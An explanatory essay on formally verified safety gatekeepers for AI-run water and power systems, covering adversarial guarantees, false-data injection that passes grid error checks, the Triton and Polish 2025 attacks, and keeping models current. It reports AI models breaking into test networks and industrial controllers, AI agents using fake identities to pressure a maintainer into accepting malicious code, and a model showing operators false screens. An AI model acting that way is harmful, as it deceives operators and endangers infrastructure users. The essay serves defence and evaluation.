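A utility should first show that refusal isn't enough. It could count the past emergencies in which a warning or a veto came too late but an action on the proposed list would have worked. The Air Force had this kind of evidence. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin, and the warning systems had not reduced the accident rate. A water company whose operators have always had time to respond has little reason to give a gatekeeper more than a veto.

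Next, the gatekeeper could run beside the real controls and record what it would have done, and staff would judge which of those actions would have been unwanted. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one unwanted action per site in ten years, a utility would need about 30 site-years without one, such as one year at 30 similar sites. Because real emergencies are rare, the utility would also have to stage some. If the gatekeeper succeeded in all of 300 varied and independent trials, the utility could be 95 per cent confident that it would fail in less than 1 per cent of similar emergencies.

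Some of these trials should include failed sensors, lost power and actions that end at a bad moment. Others should test the staff, who shouldn't know in advance which fault is coming and should face all the alarms it would really cause. A trial without these alarms could repeat Boeing's mistake about its pilots. Separate tests should cover attackers who provoke protective action, because they won't choose typical faults.

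The utility could then permit one action at a time, starting with those that do the least harm when they are unwanted. Permission to discharge a battery wouldn't extend to cutting off a district, even if the same verifier certified both. After granting each permission, the utility should check whether operators have started to keep smaller reserves, since the results of earlier trials would then no longer apply to the system it is running. Before anyone depends on a permission, the utility should also decide how many unwanted actions would end it.

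## Whether guarantees hold against human attackers

A utility can learn from its records how often lightning strikes a line or a level gauge fails. These frequencies are of little use against an attacker, who can study a proof, find an assumption it depends on and make that assumption false.

Suppose only ten of the 166 million ways to lose three components on the earlier grid of 1,000 would cause a blackout. A storm that disconnects three components at random has about a 6 in 100 million chance of hitting one of those ten combinations, but an attacker who can disconnect any three will choose one of them. Redundancy also protects less well against attackers than against chance failures. Two independent gauges will rarely both be wrong by chance, but an intruder with access to both can falsify them at the same time.

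### From a probability to a worst case

Against random disturbances ω, such as storms and equipment faults, a guarantee can take the form

Pr_ω [ harm ] ≤ δ.

Against an attacker it has to become

Pr_ω [ harm | σ ] ≤ δ for every strategy σ in Σ.

The attacker class, Σ, is the set of attacker strategies the proof covers. A strategy is a rule for choosing the attacker's next move from everything the attacker has seen so far. To define Σ, engineers must state which meters and switches an attacker can reach, how far the attacker can alter them, what the attacker knows and how much computing power the attacker has. Adding strategies to Σ can only weaken the guarantee or leave it unchanged.

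The earlier example of spare generators shows how much a guarantee depends on the class. The limit on the chance of running out of spares still holds if an attacker chooses the probability of losing a spare anew each hour, as long as that probability never exceeds 1/11. An attacker who can destroy one spare an hour is outside the class, and a grid with three spares would run out in three hours.

The proof for the water tank already covers one kind of attacker. Like the shield games, it allows for the worst behaviour in the model, so someone who opens taps to empty the tank gains nothing unless demand exceeds 15. Other attackers change what the verifier can certify when the gauge reads 25:

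| What the attacker can do | Pumping the verifier certifies |
|---|---|
| Vary demand between 5 and 15 | 10 to 25 |
| Shift the reading by up to 5 | 15 to 25 |
| Raise demand to 20 by opening hydrants | 15 to 25 |
| Shift the reading by up to 5 and raise demand to 20 | 20 to 25 |
| Replace the reading with any number | Nothing |

In the second row, the true level could be as low as 20, so the smallest certified pumping amount rises from 10 to 15. In the last row, the true level could be anywhere from 20 to 90. The pump must add at least 15 at a level of 20 but can add at most 5 at a level of 90, so no amount is safe at both levels.

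The calculation for a shifted reading is the same as for an inaccurate gauge, but the limit on the error is harder to justify. Engineers can calibrate a gauge, and averaging 100 independent readings cuts a random error to about a tenth, but an attacker can shift all 100 in the same direction. The limit of 5 units therefore needs a physical basis, such as a second gauge that nobody can reach from the network. If that gauge is accurate to within 2 units and the verifier rejects any main reading that differs from it by more than 3, every accepted reading is within 5 units of the true level.

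### False readings that fit the model

If the tank's level is 25 but an attacker makes the sensor report 45, the verifier certifies leaving the pump off, and the true level may fall to 10.

A runtime monitor might catch a sudden jump from 25 to 45. A patient attacker can avoid the jump by sending readings that the model allows. Here the pump adds 5 units an hour and the town draws 15, but the false readings imply that it draws only 5:

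| | True level | Reported level |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 45 | 45 |
| After one hour | 35 | 45 |
| After two hours | 25 | 45 |

Each reading is possible under the model, so a check against the model finds nothing wrong. A monitor that compared the readings with the town's usual demand might flag two hours of unusually low demand, but the attacker could then falsify the readings more slowly.

Grid control rooms face a larger version of this problem. They collect thousands of measurements, some of them wrong, and use a method called state estimation to find the grid conditions that fit them best. In the simplified linear version,

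*z* = *Hx* + *e*,

where *z* is the list of measurements, *x* the unknown state of the grid, *e* the measurement errors and *H* a matrix that describes how the grid is connected. The computer finds the best estimate *x̂* and then checks the mismatch ‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖. If it is above a threshold, some measurement is probably bad.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed why this check can miss a deliberate attack. If the attacker adds *Hc* to the measurements, for any list of numbers *c*, the estimate moves from *x̂* to *x̂* + *c*. The new mismatch is

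(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*,

which is exactly the old one. The false measurements describe a grid that could exist, so they agree with one another as well as the true ones did.

An attacker who changes meter readings consistently can get an unsafe action certified. Suppose line A carries 50 megawatts, line B carries 30, and a third meter measures the total, 80. If the attacker changes only A's reading to 40, the two lines add up to 70, and a check against the total finds the error. If the attacker also changes the total to 70, the readings agree. Suppose A can carry at most 55 megawatts and an AI then proposes to move 10 more onto it. The verifier calculates from the false reading that A will carry 50 and certifies the action, but A will carry 60, which is over its limit.

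The attacker needs to know how the grid is connected and to control the right meters, which Liu and colleagues call strong requirements. But in simulations of a test grid with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters, controlling ten meters was enough in most cases to give one quantity a false value of the attacker's choice.

Protecting some of the meters prevents the attack. In the example, any two protected meters are enough, because changing only the third always creates a mismatch. In general, engineers need to protect at least as many meters as there are unknown quantities, about 300 for the test grid, and to choose them well. The proof can then assume that nobody has altered those meters' readings, but this holds only as long as someone keeps the meters secure.

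### Triton

In 2017, intruders using malware known as Triton reached the safety controllers that shut down a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia when conditions become dangerous. FireEye, a security company that investigated, reported that the attackers had taken over a computer used to program these controllers and were probably developing the ability to cause physical damage. A key-operated switch on the controllers was in a position that allowed reprogramming.

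The controllers had three processors that compared results, much like the three channels of a reactor shutdown system. This protects against one processor failing by chance, but an attacker who can reprogram the controller can load the same bad program into all three. During the intrusion in August 2017, a check between the processors failed, apparently because the attackers had made a mistake, and the controllers shut the plant down safely. Investigators later linked the attackers to a shutdown in June that staff had taken for an equipment fault.

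Proving the original shutdown logic correct would not have protected against attackers who could replace that logic. A gatekeeper has the same weakness if anyone can reprogram its checker over a network.

### The attack on Poland's energy plants

On 29 December 2025, attackers stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a Polish plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, by Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, describes the attack. Operators restored the plant quickly, and no customer lost heat or power. Because maintenance was under way, plant staff first blamed a contractor's engineers. As with Triton, staff who estimated their equipment's reliability by counting faults could have recorded an attack as a random fault.

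The intruders started at a wind farm and crossed a private mobile network that a grid operator used to communicate with its equipment. The wind farm connected to the operator through a simple serial link, as the operator required. But no requirement covered the administrative interface of the router that made the connection, and the intruders used that interface. So a proof that the wind farm met the operator's requirements would have been correct even during the attack.

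At the plant, the attackers logged in to a controller that still had its default password, explored for a week, and then stopped other controllers and locked them with a new password. A gatekeeper that checked only the plant's normal commands would not have detected these actions. Before leaving, the attackers damaged the controller they had come through, which destroyed evidence. The investigation took more than three months, and CERT Polska (2026) published the results in August.

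The same campaign cut communications between grid operators and at least 30 wind and solar farms, though the farms kept generating. According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, the attackers disabled controllers by installing corrupted software. Some of these devices could check the digital signature on new software, but nobody had switched the check on, and it had a flaw that could let an attacker bypass it. At a larger heat plant, security software with no formal guarantee detected and blocked a program designed to destroy data.

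CERT Polska attributes the campaign to a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security companies ESET and Dragos named a different group with moderate confidence.

### Making the gatekeeper do the damage

An attacker may not need to defeat a gatekeeper that has the authority to act, because false readings can provoke it into harmful action. Suppose a gatekeeper must cut off a district whenever the tank is below level *t*, and an attacker can shift the reading by up to *e*. To be sure of acting in time, it has to act at any reading below *t* + *e*. By lowering the reading, the attacker can then trigger the cut at any true level below

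*t* + 2*e*.

With *t* = 30 and *e* = 5, the attacker can have the district cut off needlessly at any level from 30 up to 40. Making the gatekeeper less sensitive would prevent some of these cuts, but it would also let the attacker block a necessary one by raising the reading.

More sensors help only if the attacker can't tamper with most of them. An attacker who falsifies one of two sensors can trigger an action if either sensor is enough to trigger it, or prevent the action if both must agree. The second case is a weakness of Boeing's revised MCAS against sabotage, though not against ordinary sensor faults. With three sensors and a majority vote, the attacker must falsify two.

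*Data Attacks on Power Grids* (Deka, Baldick and Vishwanath, 2015) describes another attack, in which the attacker deliberately fails the error check so that the computer discards correct measurements as bad. For example, if three meters measure a flow of 50 and the attacker changes two of the readings to 70, the average is about 63. The unaltered reading is furthest from the average, so the computer discards it and accepts 70. To avoid detection altogether, the attacker would have to change all three. Deka and colleagues find that this kind of attack can need little more than half as many meters as an undetectable one, and that it can work on grids that resist undetectable attacks.

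Security measures can also give attackers ways to disrupt a system. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering, but warn that attackers could trigger the erasure deliberately to disable the hardware. If a pump accepts only commands signed with those keys, a vandal could stop the water by shaking the gatekeeper's box and setting off the tamper detection. An attacker could also flood the verifier with proposals so that it runs out of time and refuses good actions.

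The proof has to account for the harm each protective action does when an attacker triggers it. Discharging a battery needlessly may cost a little money, while cutting off a hospital may kill someone. Engineers could let one sensor trigger the discharge, even if an attacker can falsify its readings, but require protected measurements before the system cuts off a hospital.

### Keeping the response unpredictable

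A fixed public rule lets an attacker plan around it. Suppose a utility has one mobile generator and an attacker can cut power to either a hospital, where the harm would be 3, or a pumping station, where it would be 1. The generator prevents all harm at the site where it stands. If the rule always sends it to the hospital, the attacker chooses the pumping station and does harm of 1. If the utility instead draws lots and sends it to the hospital three times out of four, the average harm is

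- 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 for an attack on the hospital
- 1 × 3/4 = 0.75 for an attack on the pumping station.

The attacker can't do better than 0.75 on average, even if they know the odds, but the utility has to accept that the hospital will sometimes have no generator. Choosing at random doesn't reduce safety when every option has a certificate. For instance, with the tank at 25, the AI can pump a random amount from 10 to 25.

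Randomness makes auditing harder, because an auditor can check the odds but can't tell from one decision whether the utility chose at random or favoured somebody. The utility could choose its random numbers in advance, deposit them in encrypted form and reveal them after the emergency. Auditors could then check every decision, though only afterwards, and anyone who stole the numbers beforehand could predict the response.

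Keeping the model secret conflicts more directly with public oversight. The attack that Liu and colleagues describe requires knowing the grid's configuration, so publishing it would help attackers. But outsiders who can't see the model can't find a failure it omits or a limit it gets wrong. A utility could show the full model to vetted auditors and publish only the rules, but the public would then have to rely on the auditors. Secrets can also leak, as they did at Poland's larger heat plant, where the intruders stole sensitive information about its operations months before they tried to destroy its data.

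Cryptographers generally assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except its keys. Gatekeeper designers could make the same assumption in their proofs. The guarantee would then hold even if the model leaked, and the utility could still withhold details that would save an attacker time.

### Whether only proof can withstand a powerful AI

Omohundro accepts that testing works well for ordinary faults, since a system used under its test conditions should fail about as often as it did in the tests. But an attacker searches for inputs the testers never tried, and a powerful AI could search faster and more widely than people can. Omohundro concludes that only a proof can give assurance against such an attacker, because a proof covers every attack available to a stated class of attackers.

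Tegmark and Omohundro want engineers to do as cryptographers do and write down exactly what an attacker can do before proving anything. They expect every future AI of human-level generality to hack at least as well as the best human hackers. They also expect such AIs to persuade, bribe or blackmail staff, so they would have secure hardware enforce set conditions instead of leaving decisions to the discretion of small groups.

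The main objection is that attackers can exploit whatever the proofs don't cover. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves describe a hidden capacitor that someone could add to a chip. A rarely used instruction gradually charges the capacitor until it opens a back door. A proof about the chip's logic would remain valid, because the capacitor isn't part of that logic. They propose protected manufacturing and sensors that detect physical changes, but the guarantee then also depends on the factory and the sensors, which attackers can target too.

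Ordinary engineering rules have a related weakness, because they were written for people who want their designs to work. A designer who wanted a bridge to collapse could search for a design that satisfied every rule and still had a fatal flaw. If an AI proposes the designs, a proof that each one follows the rules wouldn't exclude such a flaw.

Attackers can also get around the guarantees by manipulating people. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* that, in tests in 2026, AI agents created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

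Omohundro is right about the limits of testing, but that doesn't make a proof sufficient. The attackers in the Triton and Polish cases didn't have to break a proof, and if a utility still uses default passwords, changing them would improve its security more than a proof would. A proof becomes more valuable once the utility has closed the easy ways in, as the engineers had in the helicopter test.

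### How capable AI attackers have become

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for attack exercises. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's model became the first to finish a 32-step attack on a simulated company, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates the attack would take people 20 hours. The model failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the range's ordinary computer network, so the result is weak evidence of its skill with industrial equipment.

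By May a newer version of the same model had completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* These networks had no defenders, and the model started with access to them.

AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In results published in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours per GPT-6.2 Astra run.

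The testers had disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. AISI had intended the models to break into the outer machines first, but a router it had misconfigured let them reach protected services without doing so. This made the range easier than designed, but it is also a good example of attackers using a route that careful engineers didn't know existed. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The centre added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

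Zero Energy was an office and research network, not a power plant. The consultancy Booz Allen tested AI models on real industrial controllers in its own laboratory, and the models met all eight attack goals it had set. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that in one run a model got from the outer defences to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Another model found a way to command controllers while showing false information on the operators' screens. The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols. Booz Allen sells security services, so independent laboratories should repeat the test.

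These results strengthen the case that defenders need to act quickly. They also mean a small utility can no longer assume that only a few skilled teams could attack it.

### What red-team evidence would settle the matter

The US Energy Department's Mjölnir testbed lets utilities upload AI models and measure how easily attackers can manipulate them, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. The results are useful for choosing an AI to propose actions, but a gatekeeper is supposed to keep the equipment safe even if that AI has been compromised. A test of the gatekeeper should therefore give attackers control of the AI from the start.

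The most informative trial would use two copies of a small water or power system, one with a verified gatekeeper and one with good conventional security. The engineers would first publish the class of attackers their proof covers. One red team would have to stay within that class, while another could use any route, including suppliers, maintenance laptops and staff who had agreed to take part. Both teams would have the full design, and provoking the gatekeeper into causing harm would also count as a win. Defenders would watch and respond as they would at a real utility.

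AI attackers make such a trial cheap to repeat. At $168 a run, 300 attempts, the number suggested earlier for staged emergencies, would cost about $50,000. But even if every attempt failed, engineers would know much less about the next model than about the one they had tested. If GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt on Zero Energy, engineers still could not have predicted how GPT-6 Astra would do. They should therefore repeat the trial with each new generation of models.

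If Omohundro is right, the confined team should keep failing however capable its models become. A single success would show that the proof, the checker or an assumption about the equipment was wrong. The unrestricted team would test the objection that attackers will bypass the proof. If it had to spend $200 to defeat the conventional system and $250 to defeat the gatekeeper, the proof would have added almost nothing. If defeating the gatekeeper took $200,000, and that figure stayed far above the one for the conventional system as models improved, the gatekeeper would have closed the routes that matter most.

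## Keeping models and specifications correct as systems change

Changes in the system and its surroundings are a reason to repeat such a trial, as are new AI attackers. Towns grow, utilities replace pumps and manufacturers update software, so even a proof with no mistakes can go out of date.

Suppose a new housing estate raises peak demand on the water tank from 15 to 18 units an hour. The old proof is still valid for the old model, so at level 35 the gatekeeper certifies leaving the pump off, and the level may fall to 17. The simple fallback rule of pumping 15 at any level up to 80 relies on the same outdated demand figure, so it fails too. At level 20, it can also let the level fall to 17.

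This is easy to fix by having the verifier require three more units of pumping near the lower limit and allow the pump to idle only at level 38 or above. But once peak demand exceeds the pump's maximum of 25, no safe set exists, and the utility needs a bigger pump or a limit on water use.

### A blackout that the planners' model could not reproduce

On 10 August 1996 the grid of western North America broke into four parts, losing 30,390 megawatts of demand and affecting 7.49 million customers. In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) simulated the recorded sequence of events with the region's standard model, which used data from the individual utilities. The simulated grid stabilized, but on the real grid power swings between regions grew until major lines to California disconnected, 75 seconds after generators at a large dam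 began to trip. A verifier using the standard model could have wrongly certified the grid as stable.

The engineers had to change five parts of the model to match the recordings. They added the real controls of the direct-current line to southern California and the automatic system that raises output at several dams. They removed the modeled fast response of large steam plants, since these plants may take minutes to produce more power. They also corrected the model's voltage controls on the lower Columbia River and replaced its standard description of demand with one that included air conditioners and irrigation pumps.

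The revised model closely reproduced the growing swings. This is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it looks, because the engineers adjusted the model to fit this one event, and the next blackout may depend on something else the model omits.

Afterwards, the western grid's coordinating council required performance tests of power plants, with updates every five years, according to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015). PNNL, a US government laboratory, doubted that voluntary organisations could keep up this kind of technical work while relying mostly on utilities' staff.

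### The solar farms near Odessa

Solar farms, wind farms and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices whose software settings determine how they respond to a disturbance. On 9 May 2021, protective equipment cleared a fault in Texas normally, but solar farms up to 200 miles away cut their output by more than 1,100 megawatts, according to NERC's *May/June 2021 Odessa Disturbance*. Another disturbance near Odessa in 2022 involved about 1,700 megawatts of inverter-based equipment. ESIG's *Why Aren't We Predicting Large-Scale Disturbances?* reports that modelling errors were among the key findings, as they had been after many earlier events.

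Fixing the cause of one failure didn't always prevent the next. One solar farm lost 150 megawatts in 2021 when its inverters fell out of step with the grid, and engineers disabled the protective function responsible. In 2022 the same farm lost 133 megawatts when a different function reacted to a sudden shift in the timing of the voltage. These figures come from the *Odessa 2 Update* (2022) by ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid.

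NERC (2025) counts ten large disturbances of this kind since 2016, with a combined loss of nearly 15,000 megawatts, about two-thirds of it since 2020. It also compared the settings that owners reported for 150 plants with the settings in the models of whole regional grids:

| Setting | Share of models that matched |
|---|---|
| Whether the plant responds to changes in frequency | 87% |
| How strongly it adds power when frequency falls | 46% |
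| How far frequency must fall before it adds power | 35% |
| Voltage at which it switches to its high-voltage mode | 37% |
| Voltage at which it switches to its low-voltage mode | 27% |

If the owners reported correctly, the grid models had the wrong low-voltage setting in 73 per cent of cases. But many owners didn't have the information at hand and relied on manufacturers or consultants, so some of the errors may be in the reports. Much of the disagreement arose before the models left the owners, whose own model files matched the low-voltage setting they reported only 38 per cent of the time. The comparison doesn't show how much of this is drift, because a model can be wrong from the day a plant opens.

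### What the regulators did

In May 2025 NERC issued *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling*, an alert at its highest level. The alert urged grid companies to publish what they expect of inverters, check the models they receive and review plants already in operation. It urged plant owners to keep models up to date and to track firmware updates, which can reset controls to factory values. Companies had to answer NERC's questions but faced no penalty for ignoring its advice, even though NERC had already found that owners weren't following its voluntary recommendations.

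Binding rules followed in February 2026. The US energy regulator's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (FERC, 2026) requires planners to compare their models with the grid's actual behaviour at least every 24 months. Owners of existing plants don't have to supply the most detailed type of model if the manufacturer no longer supports one. Six grid operators objected that they couldn't assess their systems accurately without those models. NERC replied that owners would have to stress their plants deliberately to build them, and that this could endanger the grid.

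It is too early to judge the new rules, but the same causes keep recurring. ERCOT's *IBRWG Update* (2026), from the grid operator's working group on inverters, again traces four 2024 disturbances in the western United States to settings, including some that firmware updates had reset. In Texas, every such event in 2025 stayed below 500 megawatts, according to ERCOT's *IBRWG Meeting Minutes* (2026). This may reflect better settings or milder faults. A revised standard on staying connected during faults narrowly failed its ballot, according to ERCOT's *IBRWG Update* of July 2026.

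Demand is also becoming harder to model. MRO's *Risk 5 Inadequate Inverter Performance and Modeling* warns that data centres connect through power electronics and can disconnect suddenly. RTO Insider's *NERC Level 2 alert* reports that most companies hadn't met NERC's recommendations on such large loads.

### From the first mismatch to restored authority

A utility with a gatekeeper would need a routine for such changes. For the tank, it could work like this:

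1. **Detect the disagreement.** The level falls from 60 to 52 in an hour while the pump adds 10. The town must have drawn 18, more than the model allows, so the runtime monitor raises an alarm.
2. **Narrow the mandate.** The gatekeeper switches to a stricter mandate that engineers proved in advance for demand of up to 20. At level 35 it now requires the AI to pump at least 5.
3. **Revise the model.** Engineers find out why demand rose. A new housing estate calls for a higher bound, but a burst pipe calls for a repair, and a faulty gauge means that demand may not have risen at all.
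4. **Find the affected proofs.** Each certificate lists its assumptions. The proof about the lower limit uses peak demand, so it has to change. The proof about the upper limit uses the lowest demand, which is still 5.
5. **Prove again.** In the tank's certificate, only the pumping required at level 20 has to change, from 15 to 18.
6. **Restore authority.** Once people have approved the new model, the gatekeeper loads the new mandate, and the AI may again leave the pump off from level 38.

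The second step works only if engineers have already prepared the stricter mandate. They also have to update promises that are not part of the proof. For example, with the pump off at level 80, staff now have 3 hours and 20 minutes to take over instead of four.

The fourth step is much harder on a grid, because thousands of proofs may share an assumption. Ammann wants ARIA's tools to keep every version of a model, accept some changes only with a proof, and recheck only what a change affects. This is still a design goal. It also requires every assumption to be recorded, because engineers can't trace an unrecorded assumption to the proofs that depend on it.

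### False alarms and missing evidence

Suppose gauge errors make demand appear to exceed the model's bound in one hour out of 100. A monitor that narrows the mandate after one such reading will do so needlessly about 88 times a year. If it waits for three in a row and the errors are independent, it will raise a false alarm about once a century. But it will then take three hours to respond to a real increase, and a stuck gauge can still cause a false alarm because its errors are not independent.

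A monitor can also only check the model against conditions that have occurred. The grid's model can have the wrong low-voltage setting for a solar farm for years without the monitor detecting the error, because the setting has no effect until a fault makes the voltage drop.

The new American standards require owners to compare simulations with measurements and also to confirm that the model's structure and values match the equipment's documented design and settings. The second check can reveal a wrong setting before any fault occurs, but not equipment that behaves differently from its documents. Engineers therefore also need to test samples in a laboratory, where they can lower the voltage without endangering the grid.

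### The cost of proving again

Updating the tank's certificate takes a minute. For a large program it can take years. Klein and colleagues, who verified the seL4 kernel, recorded what it cost to repair their proofs after three changes during development:

| Change | Size of the change | Work to repair the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| A new command that combines existing ones | One day to design and write | Less than a person-week |
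| Interrupts and memory management | Changed 12% of the existing prototype code and added 37% | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

The third change was small but broke assumptions that proofs about the whole kernel relied on. A utility therefore can't use the size of a change to estimate how much work the new proofs will take. Replacing a pump with an identical one might require no new proof, while adding a pipe that lets water flow backwards between two tanks could affect nearly every proof about the network.

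AI may reduce this effort. APOLLO, which Azim Ospanov and colleagues presented in 2025, uses the proof checker's error messages to find the parts of a proof that fail and has a language model redo only those parts. On the miniF2F mathematics problems, it raised the success rate of two general-purpose models from under 10 per cent to over 40 per cent.

These were repairs to the AI's own first drafts, and the statements to prove never changed. After a change to a physical system, the old statement may be false. For example, no AI can repair a proof that a pump keeps up with demand if demand is 26 and the pump adds at most 25. Ammann expects AI to make large proofs affordable but gives no figures for maintaining them. Researchers could get such figures from the seL4 project's history by giving an AI the old proofs and the changed code, then comparing the time it needs to update the proofs with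 the time people needed.

### Learned models with error bounds

AI could also keep the model up to date by learning from operating data. Delgrange wants learned models to come with a bound on their error, which the verifier can take into account. For example, if the model's probability for any event in the next hour is never wrong by more than 0.001, its estimate of the chance of a failure within a day is wrong by at most 2.4 percentage points.

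A guarantee that something will never happen is hard to justify from operating data, which usually support only an average over the states the system has visited. Delgrange gives the example of a delivery robot that has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor and discovers a shortcut. The robot's model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the training data don't include the forklifts that drive there.

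A low average error in training can mislead if the robot's behavior later changes. Suppose the robot took the shortcut on 1 trip in 1,000 during training, and the model is completely wrong about the shortcut but right about everything else. The average error per trip is 0.001. If the robot then starts taking the shortcut on half its trips, the average error rises to 0.5, although neither the warehouse nor the model has changed. A new AI controller on a grid could cause the same kind of shift.

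Delgrange proposes updating the error bounds as data arrive and leaving routes uncertified where the data are too sparse. He also discusses methods that accept a new controller only if it does at least as well as the old one under every model consistent with the data. These methods need a lot of data, however, and don't scale to general systems. His paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments.

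Under the same agenda, a language model would revise the specification when circumstances change, such as when something blocks a corridor, and a verifier would check the resulting model. This may be acceptable for a delivery robot, but on a power grid it would let an AI rewrite the rules that are supposed to constrain it.

### Control over updates

A change to the model can effectively change the mandate. If an intruder or a typing error lowered the tank's peak demand in the model from 15 to 10, pumping 5 at level 25 would be certified, just as it would if the limit in the specification were lowered. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as AI takes over more of the proving, which makes them more attractive targets. The rule that an AI may not alter its specification should therefore cover the model too.

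A utility could make it easier to tighten the mandate than to loosen it. If a new model covers all the system behavior the old one did and more, every action certified under it was already acceptable under the old one. For the tank, a program can check this by confirming that the new range, 5 to 18, contains the old one, 5 to 15. One engineer could make such a change immediately, while a change that loosened the mandate would need a second person's approval and a waiting period.

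Tightening can also cause harm. If an intruder raised peak demand in the model to 26, the tank would have no safe set, and the gatekeeper could no longer certify that any action would keep the tank safe indefinitely. Raising the lower limit from 20 to 40 while the tank stands at 30 would immediately put it outside its limits. Before adopting a new mandate, the gatekeeper has to check that the current state lies inside the new safe set. If it doesn't, engineers need a separate plan for bringing the system into that set.

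An intruder may be able to bring back an old, unsafe mandate without forging anything. After peak demand has risen to 18, the intruder could do this by reinstalling the old model, which still has a genuine signature and valid certificates. To prevent this, engineers can number the versions and have the gatekeeper refuse any version older than the current one. If they want to return to the old model, they can reissue it under a new number.

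If the model is learned from sensor data, an attacker who falsifies that data could also change the mandate. By making demand look low for several months, the attacker could cause the learning program to lower the bound on peak demand to 10. The utility could let new data raise the bound automatically but require human approval to lower it.

### How fast a system may change

A gatekeeper can tolerate gradual change if the model leaves some room for it. Let *m* be the gap between the real value and the model's bound at the last check, *v* the speed at which the gap closes, and *T* the longest time from one check until a mandate based on the next one is in force. The guarantee holds throughout if

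*v* × *T* ≤ *m*.

Suppose peak demand is 15 and engineers set the bound at 18, so *m* is 3. If they check every 24 months, the longest interval the American standards allow for grid models, and take six months to revise the mandate, *T* is 30 months. Peak demand may then rise by at most 0.1 units a month. With monthly checks and one month of work, it may rise by 1.5 units a month. The margin requires the AI to pump more near the lower limit than current demand requires. Even at 0.1 units a month, demand would reach the pump's limit of 25 in a little over eight years, after which faster proofs wouldn't help.

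The formula doesn't cover sudden changes, such as a firmware update that alters thousands of inverters overnight. Engineers have to revise the model and the proofs before such a change takes effect. NERC already urges owners to make sure their models reflect a change before they make it. Owners could also install updates in batches small enough that the grid could survive losing a whole batch, and test the new firmware against simulated faults between batches.

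A utility could measure *T* by planting errors. Engineers would change a setting at a test site without telling the staff who watch the monitor, and time each step until a correct mandate was back in force. Some of the planted errors should matter only during a fault, since ordinary monitoring is most likely to miss those. Regulators could measure how quickly models decay by repeating NERC's comparison of settings at the same plants every year. If 95 per cent of the settings matched one year and 88 per cent the next, with no corrections in between, the share that matched would be falling by 7 percentage points a year.

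The frequency of changes also matters. If an unannounced change puts the gatekeeper under its narrowed mandate every 90 days and restoring the full mandate takes 30 days, the AI has its full mandate two-thirds of the time. If restoring it takes 90 days, the AI never regains it, and the utility should judge the gatekeeper by what the AI can do under the narrowed mandate.

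## Separate gatekeepers for infrastructures that depend on each other

A gatekeeper that narrows its mandate can invalidate a proof about a neighbouring system. Suppose the grid's gatekeeper becomes stricter and starts switching off pumping stations during the evening peak. The proof about the water tank assumes that the pump can add up to 25 units every hour, which is no longer true even though the water company has changed nothing.

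Each gatekeeper treats the other's system as fixed. In the grid's model, the pumping station is just a load, and switching it off breaks no rule. In the water company's model, electricity is always available. With the tank at 25, the water gatekeeper certifies pumping 10, the grid gatekeeper cuts the power, and the level may fall to 10 even though both gatekeepers acted on valid proofs.

Similarly, *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) claims to give the first formal proof that two agents may together reach a forbidden result that neither can reach alone, if the result requires several capabilities at once. For example, a street might flood only if a gate is open while a pump is running. If one gatekeeper controls the gate and another the pump, neither can cause the flood alone, so both may lack a rule against it.

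### Promises that depend on other promises

An assume-guarantee contract states that one component keeps its promise as long as the others keep theirs. Computer scientists write it as

⟨*A*⟩ *C* ⟨*G*⟩,

which means that component *C* guarantees *G* if *A* is true. Amir Pnueli formulated the method for computer programs in 1985.

For the tank, such a contract might contain two promises. If the pump is off and demand is 15, a tank at 65 takes three hours to fall to its lower limit of 20. The water gatekeeper can therefore promise to keep the level at 65 or above whenever the pump has power, and the grid gatekeeper can promise that no pumping outage lasts more than three hours. In return, the grid gatekeeper may switch the pump off for up to three hours in a shortage.

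A longer outage requires more stored water, which leaves the AI less freedom:

| Longest outage | Level the tank must hold | Range left for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 70 units |
| 1 hour | 35 | 55 units |
| 3 hours | 65 | 25 units |
| 4 hours | 80 | 10 units |

The maximum is four hours, because demand can vary by 10 units from one hour to the next and the AI needs a range of at least 10 units.

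This contract still allows a second outage before the tank has refilled. After a three-hour outage the level may be 20, and another outage an hour later would take it below the limit. With the pump at full power and demand at 15, the tank gains 10 units an hour, so it needs four and a half hours to get back to 65. The grid gatekeeper therefore also has to promise the pump at least that many hours of full power before the next outage.

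### When the promises form a circle

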